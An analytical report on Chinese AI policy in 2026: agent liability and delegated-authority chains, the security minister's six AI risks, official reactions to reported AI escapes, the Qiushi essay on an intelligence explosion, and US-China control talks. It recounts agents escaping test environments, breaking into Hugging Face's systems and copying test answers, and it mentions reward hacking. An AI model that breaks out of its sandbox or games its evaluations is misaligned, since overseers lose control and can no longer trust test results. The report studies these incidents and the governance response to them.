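虎嗅网 considers responsibility the least developed part of the system. Yu Rui, a researcher at an institute of the Ministry of Public Security, told the same conference that an agent cannot bear legal responsibility, so the people, organisations and platforms behind it must. He wants agents to have digital identities that others can check and trace. That would help the police find out whose agent sent the money, but wouldn't settle who pays. The woman gave the permissions, the app's maker chose the defaults, another company may have trained the model, and the payment service accepted the new account. Each could fairly blame the others. The May guidelines leave most of this to platform rules and user agreements, which the companies write.

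Independent testing is also at an early stage. The regulators encourage third-party tests and want to "explore" a system for evaluating agents' security. Reuters notes that China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, as the American developer Anthropic advocates. The regulators have drafts to build on, such as *Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents* (Han, Chen and colleagues, July 2026), which proposes 55 measures, with tests that include simulated attacks. The researchers, who work for the state-owned telecoms company China Mobile, submitted the draft to an international internet standards body. Such a benchmark provides independent testing only if someone other than the developer runs it and can publish bad results.

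The hardest gap to fill concerns agents that pass work to other agents. In 虎嗅网's example, a user gives a personal agent 5,000 yuan to book a flight. It hires a travel agent, which uses a flight agent, which asks a payment agent for the money. The commentary proposes that authority may shrink along such a chain but never grow:

Authority(child) ⊆ Authority(parent)

The second agent may do only what the first was allowed to do. This rule would stop the payment agent from spending 6,000 yuan or renting a car that nobody asked for.

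It doesn't limit total spending, however. If the personal agent hires one agent for the flight and another for a hotel, and gives each its full limit of 5,000 yuan, neither has more authority than its parent, but together they can spend 10,000. Someone would have to keep a shared running balance, and it isn't clear who would do that if different companies run the two agents. The May guidelines list agent identity, "compliant payments" and conflict resolution only as technologies to research.

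## The State Security Minister's article of September 2026

On 13 September 2026, Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security (MSS), published an article on AI in *China Cyberspace* (中国网信), the CAC's official magazine. *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Business Standard, called it one of Beijing's most detailed warnings yet about the technology. Chen worries more about people who use AI to do harm on purpose than about agents that exceed their instructions and do harm by accident.

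### Chen and the regulator's magazine

*Counter-Espionage and State Security* (Greitens, 2025) reports that Chen has a physics degree and was a senior aide to Xi when Xi ran Zhejiang province in the 2000s. He later helped direct the Party's response to COVID-19 in Wuhan and led a campaign to enforce discipline and loyalty among police, courts and security services. He is therefore close to Xi, and as head of a counter-intelligence service, his job is to look for enemies.

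The magazine matters because the officials who write the rules for public AI services are likely to read it, but the CAC doesn't necessarily adopt the views published there. A few months earlier, Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, complained in the magazine that companies build models first and add safety later, according to Trivium China's *Policy advisor criticizes AI safety practices* (2026).

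The timing of Chen's article was fairly routine. It appeared the day before China's annual cybersecurity week, and he had also written for the magazine in September 2025.

### The six risks

The financial news site JRJ printed Chen's six risks at length in *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026). He puts political security first, writing that "hostile forces" use deepfakes, AI-generated text and pictures, and automated accounts that pose as ordinary people to produce political rumours cheaply and in bulk. He says they aim to stir up antagonism and so threaten the political system and its ideology. As in the domestic rumour cases, the state would lose control while the AI remained under the control of the people using it.

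Chen introduces this risk by saying that, as of June 2026, more than 500 million people in China had used AI products and models were processing over 140 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. That is about 280,000 tokens a day per user, far more than most people read or type, so companies and automated software must account for much of the total. Neither figure measures how much of this use is hostile.

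His second risk is cyberattack. Chen names two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a new phase in which AI finds software flaws on an industrial scale and attacks run automatically. For example, an intruder might use one flaw to get into a power company's email, another to find an administrator's password, and a third to reach the system that controls the grid. A skilled team could take weeks to connect these steps, but if a model can do it alone, many more people can attempt the attack.

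Chen did not allege that anyone had used either model against China, as Martin (2026) points out in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*. Others share his worry. The Five Eyes intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries had given a similar warning in June, and Wang Jingtao, a deputy head of the CAC, called AI-driven attacks a "key variable" for national cybersecurity that same week, according to Economic Daily's *人工智能重塑网络安全治理格局* (2026). Some of the alarm also serves commercial interests. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" in a speech promoting his company's product, according to Trivium China's *Zhou Hongyi pitches a “Chinese Mythos”* (2026).

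When Chen wrote, there was less evidence of actual attacks than of capability. Martin reported record numbers of newly discovered flaws but no matching rise in attacks. By late November, however, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026).

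Espionage and leaks are third on the list. Foreign agencies can use AI to collect scattered public information and build profiles of people and institutions. Chinese users make this easier when they paste sensitive documents into foreign chatbots. Chen also mentions OpenClaw (the "lobster"), because an outsider could take over the permissions its user has granted.

The fourth risk is technological monopoly. Chen accuses certain countries of using their lead in computing power and AI research to hold others back through export controls, control of standards and closed-source models. This is largely a complaint about American trade policy, though a country that can't buy advanced chips may find it harder to defend itself against attackers who can.

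Chen lists strain on "social governance" fifth and warfare last. He thinks the side with more precise algorithms for detection, judgment and strikes will control the battlefield, and cites the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran. He had used nearly the same example in an April essay for *Qiushi*, quoted in Trivium China's *China's spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026).

### How AI could weaken the state without an enemy

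Social governance (社会治理) is the Party's term for managing society, from local services and disputes to public order. The risk to it is the only one of Chen's six that could arise without a foreign government or hostile group. He says it arises because opaque algorithms and poisoned (deliberately corrupted) data can amplify existing prejudice, and misuse of personal information can destroy users' trust. He also attributes it to the difficulty of establishing who is responsible for automated decisions, and to AI developing faster than the laws and ethical rules that should restrain it.

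Suppose a city uses a model to decide who gets subsidised housing. The model learned from ten years of files, in which clerks were unusually hard on migrants from one rural county. It rejects four in ten applicants from that county and one in ten of all others. A rejected family asks for the reason, but the clerk can't see one. The housing bureau blames the supplier, which blames the bureau's old files. Under the appeal rules, the reviewer must examine the official's reasoning, but the model made the decision.

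Nobody has attacked the city, and the model is working as its developer built it. The bureau could switch it off that afternoon. But until someone works out what went wrong, the bureau can't defend its decisions or reliably correct them. Several thousand families from the same county now share a grievance. The state has lost some control over its administration, and once the families gather outside the bureau, officials also have an ordinary social stability problem.

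Chen emphasizes the law. He admits quite frankly that existing rules "frequently lag" behind in practice, which makes effective regulation difficult. Two months earlier, Xinhua's *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026) had presented China's growing collection of AI rules as proof of steady improvement. Both accounts can be true, since a country can pass many rules about chatbots and still have none that establishes who is responsible for an automated refusal.

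Government policy is also increasing the exposure. The AI Plus programme promotes AI in city management, public safety and law enforcement, as Cowhig (2026) notes in *PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, which introduces a partial translation of Chen's article. Each new use lets officials make decisions faster, but they may be unable to explain those decisions.

### What the order implies

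The main danger in Chen's list is that hostile people will use AI against Party rule. Catherine Thorbecke emphasized this in her Straits Times column, *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). American technology leaders had spent the previous week warning that AI might destroy humanity, but Chen's essay, she wrote, "doesn't mention human extinction".

The Chinese text of the six risks supports her claim. It describes no extinction scenario and no AI that resists shutdown, copies itself or seeks power. The closest it comes to a loss of control over machines is the hijacked "lobster", where the user loses control to another person, and automated decisions for which nobody can be held responsible.

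The order of the six dangers is weaker evidence of which one Chen considers most likely. He may believe it is AI-made propaganda, but he would probably have put that first anyway. A government white paper of May 2025, *新时代的中国国家安全*, has a section headed "persist in putting political security first", and a security minister would be unlikely to depart from that. Chen's April list of threats to China also began with foreign-backed subversion.

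The absence of runaway AI is more informative, because doctrine didn't require Chen to leave it out. Xi had raised the danger in July, and TC260 did so again the day after Chen's article, so it was politically safe for Chen to include it among his risks. The simplest explanation is that an intelligence service deals with people who have intentions, and leaves a model that disables its own off switch to engineers. If so, the list is a poor guide to what the leadership as a whole fears.

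### Remedies, old and new

Chen wants departments to coordinate more closely and to strengthen security reviews, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). He also calls for a platform to supervise AI security, more research on chips and software, and faster work on dedicated laws. Most of these ideas have precedents in what he and his ministry had proposed before:

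| Proposal in September 2026 | Nearest earlier proposal |
|---|---|
| Closer coordination between departments | Better coordination against espionage (2024) |
| A platform to monitor AI risks and give early warning | Monitoring and early warning for cyberattacks (2025) |
| Research on basic AI principles, chips and software | Technological self-reliance (2024), independent core technologies (2025) |
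| Specific laws on AI research, development, use and oversight | General use of law as a national security tool (2023) |

The 2024 entries come from Greitens and from Chen's own *Fully Implement the Overall National Security Outlook*, and the 2025 entries come from Jiang's *Security minister warns of growing cyberthreats* (2025).

The proposal for laws is the most significant because, unlike the 2023 chatbot rules, a law that covered research and development could apply to a dangerous model still in the laboratory. Chen wants such a law mostly to counter enemies and espionage, but it could also help with a model that escapes its developer's control.

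His ministry's attention to AI grew gradually. In an earlier article for the CAC's magazine, apparently from 2023, Chen warned of AI-driven cognitive warfare but called vulnerable infrastructure the "biggest hidden risk", according to Liu Zhen's *From AI to data leaks, cyber dangers threaten China’s infrastructure*. His September 2025 article dealt with foreign containment, infiltration, hacking and terrorism, and mentioned AI mainly as a force behind industrial change.

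Warnings to the public were narrower and more practical. In July 2025 the MSS used its WeChat account to warn about deepfakes, AI-generated rumours and leaks of personal data, according to Global Times' *China's state security ministry warns AI could become 'hidden weapon' if misused* (2025). It warned about poisoned training data that August, as Lan Xinzhen (2025) reported in Beijing Review, and again in April 2026, according to Trivium China. MLex's *China turns AI scrutiny to gateways connecting users to models* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the ministry warned about "relay stations", services that give users access to many models through one gateway.

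Those posts called on ordinary people to be careful, whereas the September article calls on the state to build institutions and pass laws. It is also entirely about AI and names particular American models. Its claim about cognitive warfare is the oldest part.

### Is anyone waging cognitive warfare on China?

Cognitive warfare (认知战) means trying to change how an opponent's people think and feel, so that they turn against one another or their government. In July 2025 the MSS said hostile foreign forces had made deepfake videos to cause panic in China. It also accused "certain Western countries" of running large numbers of accounts to exploit arguments about gender and labour disputes.

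In Global Times' report, the ministry identified no video, account or country. Intelligence services often have good reasons to withhold such details, but without them outsiders cannot check the accusation. The subject matter also makes foreign posts hard to identify, because a woman angry about discrimination and a foreign agent posing as one may write the same post. Greitens suggests that the MSS monitors domestic dissidents and minorities perhaps because Chinese leaders are convinced that foreigners support them. Someone with that belief will tend to suspect foreign involvement in a real labour dispute.

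There is good evidence that at least one foreign government has tried something similar. In March 2024 the Reuters reporters Joel Schectman and Christopher Bing described a covert CIA operation that began in 2019. Former American officials told them that a small team had used fake online identities to spread damaging stories about Xi's government, including claims that Party members were hiding money abroad. Reuters could not establish the operation's effect. The operation began three years before ChatGPT, so it supports Chen's claim that foreign opponents work this way against China, but not his claim about how they use AI.

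The police's AI rumour cases are some evidence against the minister's view, since most of the people involved wanted followers or sales. The cases can't rule out foreign operations, because the MSS would be more likely than the police to handle those. But they do suggest that most AI rumours the Chinese public encounters have more ordinary origins.

Evidence about China-linked groups that use AI abroad is more detailed. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese propaganda network, had used its models to write posts in Chinese, English, Japanese and Korean. A month earlier Microsoft had reported that a China-linked group spread AI-generated material during Taiwan's January 2024 election, including a recording, probably fake, of the businessman Terry Gou endorsing a candidate. Neither company found that the material had made much difference. Both are American and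 have reason to publicise threats from China, but they described particular operations that other researchers can check.

Governments on both sides have run or tolerated covert influence campaigns, and AI makes such campaigns cheaper. No AI-driven foreign campaign on the public record has come close to threatening Party rule. Censorship and real-name accounts also make China a harder target than Taiwan, where foreign accounts can join public debate directly.

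Chen also does not mention China's own hacking. Greitens writes that American agencies have repeatedly linked sophisticated attacks to groups affiliated with Chen's ministry, though Beijing routinely denies conducting such operations. Days before Chen's article, Anthropic reported that a Chinese-speaking group had used Claude to find previously unknown flaws in a major security product. Anthropic identified two of the group's members as undergraduates in Hunan. The case supports Chen's argument that AI lowers the skill an attacker needs, although he had other attackers in mind.

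### Assessment, bid for power or message

Bloomberg's reporters read the article as a threat assessment in which Chen views AI mainly in terms of political control, foreign threats and rivalry between states. This reading fits the text well, since Chen gives a mechanism for each risk and recent examples of several, and the CAC and Western governments share the concern about hacking. But the assessment is incomplete because he gives no probabilities and no evidence that would let a reader compare a deepfake campaign with an attack on the power grid.

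It is also reasonable to read the article as a bid for institutional power. The MSS has grown more visible and apparently more influential under Xi, and it has intruded on other agencies' subjects before. While Premier Li Qiang was telling foreign executives at the China Development Forum that the country was open for business, the ministry posted a warning about spying by foreign consultancies. If officials come to treat AI as a matter of hostile forces and espionage, they will need to involve the MSS in AI policy. According to Caixin's *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理* (2026), Chen links better AI governance to the five-year plan's reforms of the national security system, which supports this reading.

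However, China Daily does not report that the MSS would run the proposed platform, and several of the remedies would mostly benefit others. Money for chip research goes to laboratories and companies, and the CAC would probably gain a good deal from a new AI law. A minister who wanted to take work from the CAC might also have chosen a different magazine. Chen may only want a larger role for his ministry in a system that other bodies run. A decision on who operates the platform would be much better evidence than anything in the article.

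Cybersecurity week is enough to explain the date of Chen's article. The argument that the article was a message to Washington rests mostly on timing. It appeared a day after Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that companies and democracies coordinate on AI safety, and observers expected Trump and Xi to meet on 24 September, according to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026). But Bloomberg found no sign that anyone had coordinated the timing, and Chen did not mention the American calls to slow down.

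Parts of the article do address foreigners. Chen opposes "hegemonism and technological barriers", and calls AI an international public good that should help poorer countries catch up. This is closer to an appeal to those countries than an offer to the United States. Chen also repeats Xi's July complaint about governments that stretch the idea of national security to cover AI, though his own article treats propaganda, trade, administration and war as national security problems. Beijing would answer that Xi was objecting to countries that put their own security above everyone else's. American officials defend their chip controls much as Chen defends his proposals, as protection against a rival that might use AI to do harm.

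## The 2026 escapes from test environments and the Party's response

Chen Yixin's six risks do not include AI escaping its operators' control, although two such cases had been in the news that summer. In July 2026, agents from the American company OpenAI escaped a cybersecurity test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In August, the American firm Frontier Security reported that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 had bypassed the limits of a British government test environment, according to The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026).

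In the first case, OpenAI lost control of its agents, and Hugging Face lost control of some of its own systems. In the second, only the testers lost control, because Kimi K3 did not intrude on anyone else's computers. Neither case disturbed public order in China. But TC260 had described AI escape as a future possibility since 2024, and a leading developer had now admitted that something like it had happened. Party writers and officials had to decide whom to blame and whether the danger was a reason to slow down.

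### Xi's speech in July

Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, around the time of the Hugging Face intrusion, but he mentioned no incident. In the official English text, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), he asks countries to establish laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and to "ensure that AI is always under human control". He adds that they must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

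The passage on control was the second of Xi's four points. The first was about openness, innovation and using AI across the economy. He later compared AI to a fine horse that should gallop with "both speed and stability". Xi made specific commitments to developing countries, including 5,000 places on AI training and seminar programmes over five years, but he attached no budget, deadline or technical threshold to the passage on control.

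ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, written the next day, concluded that Xi had put technical AI safety on the highest policy agenda. This fairly describes his words, but in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, one contributor pointed out that "controllability" (可控) had long been a theme of Chinese AI policy. An official in the audience could therefore have heard either a warning about AI escaping control or the usual demand that chatbots be obedient. Xi's separate remark about loss of control makes the first reading more likely.

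ChinaTalk cites a Reuters report of 7 July that regulators were considering restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models. Such a restriction would limit which foreigners could use a model, but it would do nothing about one that escaped from a laboratory in Beijing.

### Blaming the American market

On 24 July, the website of *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, published the first Party commentary on the Hugging Face case, Zhong Yan's (钟言) *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026). The title roughly means "Who takes the blame for AI possibly getting out of control?" The commentary did not appear in the printed journal, which carries more weight. Zhong compares the agents to an exam candidate who climbs out of the exam room and searches the teacher's office for the answers.

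Zhong argues that an AI system can produce only safe sentences and still do something unsafe, because hundreds or thousands of small operations can combine into a course of action its designers never imagined. This argument is striking on a Party website because the binding rules on chatbots mostly test what the chatbots say. Zhong also reports the physicist and AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that humans lose control of AI completely, and the scepticism of Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, but sides with those who think the risk is real.

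Zhong argues that the European Union regulates AI so strictly that it holds back innovation, while the United States lets the market lead and pays little attention to safety. Zhong sees the OpenAI case as one result of the American approach.

This is plausible but poorly supported. Zhong reports that OpenAI's researchers had deliberately lowered the models' safety restrictions to find the limit of their abilities, which a stricter regulator might have questioned. But Zhong doesn't identify a missing American rule or a Chinese one that would have helped. China's 2023 chatbot measures exempt development and internal use, so a Chinese company could probably have run a similar test without registering the model. By 11 August, 29 members of the US House of Representatives had asked OpenAI how it monitored its agents during tests, and 22 had written to Anthropic about similar incidents, according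 to *Kimi K3“越狱”，跑到GitHub“抄答案”！是失控还是测试有漏洞？* (2026), a report in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻. Although these letters came after the damage, they are evidence that American politicians were not indifferent.

Zhong's remedies are close to existing Chinese policy. Zhong says leading companies should develop AI prudently and build in guardrails, and that agents need clear limits on what they may decide, with records that let people trace their actions. Zhong insists that refusing to develop or use AI is never the answer.

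### When the model was Chinese

Two weeks later, a similar case involved Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Moonshot declined to comment to 每日经济新闻, whose report quotes no Chinese regulator but does quote both sides of a foreign dispute over what had happened. Frontier Security blamed insufficient safeguards in Kimi K3. A spokesperson for the British institute called Frontier's claims inaccurate and irresponsible, and said Frontier had set up the institute's software wrongly. Frontier replied that it had used the default settings.

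If the institute is right, the escape had more to do with weak security in the test environment than with the model's skill. The model still got out and obtained answers it was supposed to work out for itself.

Wang Tiezhen, who used to run Hugging Face's work with developers in the Asia-Pacific region, stressed that Kimi K3 had attacked nobody. 每日经济新闻 made a similar argument, using figures from a joint British and American government assessment. In a test of exploiting software flaws, Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent and the leading American model scored 76.2 percent. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, while the strongest American model completed 28.5.

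These figures are only partly reassuring. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts, and the two institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it was inside them. It is also an open-weight model, so Moonshot can't recall downloaded copies. Wang wanted auditors independent of the AI companies to be in place before models became better at attacking.

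Moonshot's engineers had been more forthcoming than its press staff. Their technical report on Kimi K3, published eleven days before the case became public, warned that stronger agents explore their surroundings more aggressively and may try "reward hacking", earning a good score without doing the task as intended. In early experiments, agents' unexpected actions had repeatedly crashed the system they were running on. The engineers isolated the agents more strictly but still wanted the agents to explore as freely as possible, because agents that can't explore are less capable.

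Party and state writers were more willing to name American models than Chinese ones. Zhong named GPT-5.6 Sol, and Chen named products from Anthropic and OpenAI in September. Version 3.0 of TC260's Framework described models breaking out of tests but named none of them. The difference is partly understandable, since the OpenAI agents broke into another organisation's systems and Kimi K3 did not. Still, no Chinese agency seems to have publicly asked Moonshot for an explanation, which is a poor sign for enforcement.

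The two cases also gave Chinese developers an argument for open models, even though such models are hard to control. Hugging Face, the victim of the escaped model in July, used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from China's Z.ai, to investigate the intrusion after more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful, according to the Reuters overview in The Straits Times.

### "Fearmongering" in September

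The next official response was to an American proposal. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing for a global slowdown in AI development. He predicted that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months unless researchers agreed to slow down. He also wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the world, and that the United States should keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China.

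Asked about the essay two days later, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and said all parties should work together on AI. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) also describes a dismissive editorial in the state-run newspaper Global Times.

Guo's remark does not amount to a denial that AI could escape control. He was answering a question about an essay that warned about both machines and China, and "fearmongering" could refer to either warning. Four days before he spoke, Global Times reported in China that three Anthropic researchers feared out-of-control AI could destroy humanity within the decade. Cowhig translated that report. On the day of Guo's press conference, TC260 published a warning that AI was showing a self-accelerating trend.

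*Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) presents the two positions together, and they are compatible. Officials in Beijing could believe the danger was real and still reject a slowdown combined with chip controls, which must have seemed likely to leave China behind for good. President Trump played down the idea of a slowdown for much the same reason, saying that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins".

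### What company leaders said

Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, doubted that Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the risks that Americans were debating. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) quotes him, via Reuters, as saying that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" so they could "also feel the risks". Xu acknowledged a need for balance.

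The British and American test results give Xu some support, because Kimi K3 was well behind the strongest American model. But his remark is odd advice, because a company that hurries towards a danger to understand it may have little time left to prepare. Huawei also sells AI chips, so it would profit if Chinese developers sped up.

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, co-wrote a paper warning that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy". Thorbecke calls the warning blunt, and it is notable coming from the head of a leading laboratory. But one word in a technical paper with several authors is weak evidence of what Liang thinks about human survival, since an engineer might use the same word to describe an agent that deletes the wrong folder.

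Other developers talk about self-improving AI mainly as something to build. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). The writer has the impression that Chinese companies have come to believe in human-level AI, but not in AI far more capable than humans.

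ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* offers a related explanation. More and more Chinese scientists see self-improvement as a promising route to human-level AI, but they don't generally expect a rapid loop in which software rewrites itself. People who expect slow improvement have less reason to fear a sudden loss of control, since there would be time to notice and intervene. This makes it more surprising that the idea of a sudden leap appeared in the Party's own journal.

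### The November essay in *Qiushi*

On 16 November *Qiushi* carried *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), an essay on the practical challenges of governing AI globally. It became famous for a one-sentence warning that frontier models already show signs of breaking away from human constraints, that AI may develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), and that this could even threaten human survival.

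The essay is signed Qing Yuan (青原) and gives no post or institution, so readers can't tell whether the author advises the leadership or teaches at a university. Qing Yuan may not be a single person, because Party publications often use pen names for articles written by a group. The essay appeared in the printed journal, which gives it more standing than Zhong's commentary in July.

Translators disagree somewhat about the key term, 智能爆发. Jacquesthibs notes that some Chinese readers take it as a looser "intelligence burst". The more literal Chinese for "intelligence explosion" is 智能爆炸, which the columnist Yu (余华莘) had used in August for AI that automates its own research and fits a decade's progress into a year. 爆发 is the word for a volcano erupting or an epidemic breaking out. Qing Yuan might have meant only a period of very fast progress. "Intelligence explosion" fits better, because the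 essay has already described advanced agents as continually evolving by themselves. The phrase about human survival is clear under either reading.

The rest of the essay is about why countries fail to govern AI together. Qing Yuan thinks the technology changes too quickly for rules written for today's products, and that its dangers cross borders. The examples are fake recordings of politicians, military software that misjudges a situation and escalates a conflict, and automated attacks on water and power systems. Qing Yuan claims that such attacks hit several cities in 2026 but does not name the cities.

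Qing Yuan then describes a world divided by wealth and values, citing World Bank figures that a few rich countries account for 87 percent of large models and 91 percent of the industry's venture capital. Qing Yuan writes that international talks are slow and scattered among too many forums, and that certain countries make things worse with export controls and exclusive clubs. The United States is the obvious target, though the essay does not name it.

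The remedies Qing Yuan proposes are mild for a threat to human survival. Countries would share tools that detect risks and fakes, help poorer countries with computing power and training, and work through the United Nations and the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Because rival powers distrust each other, they would begin with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and take up harder ones later.

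That plan is hard to reconcile with Qing Yuan's own complaint in the essay that agreeing on a single global standard can take years while AI changes daily. Negotiators who start with weather warnings might still be building trust when the intelligence explosion arrives.

The essay calls for safety "red lines" but doesn't specify them. It also defends each country's right to choose how it regulates AI and asks governments to leave room for industry to experiment. It doesn't ask anyone to slow or pause AI development, and it proposes no limit on the computing power used to train a model, no inspection of laboratories and no new duty for Chinese companies.

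### A shift, a journal's opinion or diplomacy

According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls the essay the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. This could be a sign that the Party's view has changed. In 2024 and 2025, TC260's drafters wrote that they could not rule out AI escaping control. Zhong had mostly left the frightening claims to foreigners such as Hinton and Elon Musk. Qing Yuan makes the claim directly and writes that the signs are already visible.

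The idea was not new in China. In January the Party's main newspaper, People's Daily, printed *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (2026), a conversation about superintelligence with the scientist Zeng Yi. In July Zeng told the World Peace Forum in Beijing that the risk of AI replacing humans and causing their extinction had always existed, Guancha reported in *曾毅：AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026). Wang Yingchun's 2025 commentary for the CAC's website had also mentioned humanity's survival.

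The claim seems to have moved from scientists to increasingly official publications. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* uses Sheehan's phrase "world of ideas" for the experts whose arguments inspire and frame Chinese policy. The essay could be a late stage in the movement of the claim from these experts into policy, but many ideas that appear in journals never become policy.

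A more cautious reading, which jacquesthibs also mentions, is that the essay is the journal's own view. The text offers some support for this. Qing Yuan's discussion of remedies takes whole sentences from Xi's July speech, including the four systems and the demand that AI remain under human control. Zhong had copied the same passage, and by November it was clearly standard wording. The intelligence explosion and the threat to survival are not in Xi's speech, so someone at the journal must have chosen to add them or leave them in.

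The essay appeared three days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen, but this is weak evidence for the diplomatic reading, because *Qiushi* comes out twice a month and its second November issue was due then anyway. The subject matter is better evidence, because a threat to all of humanity is a good reason for every country to join a global system of governance. The essay recommends China's organisation as a home for such a system and blames American export controls for the lack of trust. But a writer who only wanted to impress foreigners would have had little reason to frighten Party officials, who are the journal's main readers.

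The cautious reading has the most support so far. Diplomacy explains the remedies well but the warning less well. Nobody has yet identified a decision that resulted from the essay, which was less than three weeks old in early December.

Later events could change this assessment. If the leadership's view has shifted, Xi or an official summary of a Politburo meeting should eventually mention a threat to human survival in a text meant for domestic officials, and regulators should start supervising powerful models before release. If such language appears only in speeches to foreigners and before summits, diplomacy would be the better explanation. If the language reflected the journal's own view, other writers may stop using it without anyone issuing a correction. Another case like Kimi K3 would be the most useful test, because a regulator that publicly questioned the company and published the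 findings would be much stronger evidence of concern than another essay.

### What Washington and Beijing wrote down

In July, the US and Chinese governments were already preparing the first official AI talks of Trump's current administration, DW reported. At the September summit, Xi repeated to Trump that AI must stay under human control. The American side announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

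Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The next day Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI but didn't explain what these would be. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. jacquesthibs found China's record of the meeting short and not much more detailed. It includes the familiar demand to keep AI "always under human control", as Thorbecke reported in a December column, *The AI arms race has a new front*. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) noted that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement Bessent described.

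Without a text, the military promise in particular is open to dispute. A human is involved in the decision whether they spend ten seconds approving a list of targets drawn up by software or a day checking each target, and each government can decide later which of these it agreed to.

The incident channel is more concrete, but Beijing might not answer it. Thorbecke recalls that Beijing declined a Pentagon call on a crisis line during the 2023 Chinese balloon crisis. She also points out that such a channel works only after something has gone wrong, and she would prefer companies and researchers to exchange information directly.

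Suppose a model escapes from a test in Hangzhou and gets into the computers of a hospital in Ohio. The laboratory's engineers notice the next day. They first have to tell their managers, who know that the company may lose customers and possibly its permission to operate. The managers then tell a regulator, who has to decide whether this counts as an incident and whether to admit it to a rival government. The hospital might find out sooner from its own security staff, just as Hugging Face learned about OpenAI's agents without having to wait for a government.

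## Emergency planning and the unfinished AI law

Chinese officials have long had to report disasters to Beijing, though telling Washington about an AI accident would be new. Since 2024, officials have been extending China's emergency system, built for floods, epidemics and riots, to cover AI. That work is further along than the general AI law, which scholars began drafting in 2023 and the legislature has not yet debated.

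### How AI entered the emergency system

Five texts made up most of the groundwork:

| Text | Words on AI | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Third Plenum decision, July 2024 | "Establish an AI safety oversight system" | Party decision, which officials must carry out but courts don't apply |
| National emergency plan, February 2025 | "AI safety", in a list of things to monitor | Instruction to Party committees and governments at every level |
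| Politburo study session, April 2025 | "Technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response" | Guidance from Xi, with no legal force |
| Party proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan, October 2025 | "Strengthen AI governance", partly through better laws | Basis for the plan, which shapes budgets and officials' incentives |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law, in force January 2026 | Strengthen "risk monitoring and assessment" and safety oversight | Law, but the duty falls on the state and has no penalty |

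The Central Committee's Third Plenum set the Party's reform programme for the years to 2029. The programme's clause on AI (建立人工智能安全监管制度) is in a passage on public safety, near clauses on food, medicines and biosecurity. This placement suggests the drafters were thinking of accidents as well as forbidden content.

Seven months later the Central Committee and the State Council issued the *National Emergency Response Plan* (国家突发事件总体应急预案, 2025), which replaced a version from 2005. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) takes the plan as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering AI catastrophes on the scale of a natural disaster, because it mentions AI safety alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. This reads a lot into one phrase, which appears in a list of things for officials to monitor that also includes crop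 pests, traffic and unusual movements in finance. The plan's definitions of the kinds of emergency include cybersecurity, data security and information security incidents, but do not mention AI.

Xi spoke about AI emergencies at one of the Politburo's regular study sessions in April 2025, using a phrase that has since become standard. TC260 had published a draft emergency guide for AI services in December 2024, so Xi was probably adding his authority to work that had started at a lower level.

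The new article in the Cybersecurity Law requires the state to support AI research, training data and computing power, and to improve ethical rules and oversight. It places no obligations on companies, but it gives the CAC and other regulators the legal basis they need to issue ministry rules.

### A false notice from a bank

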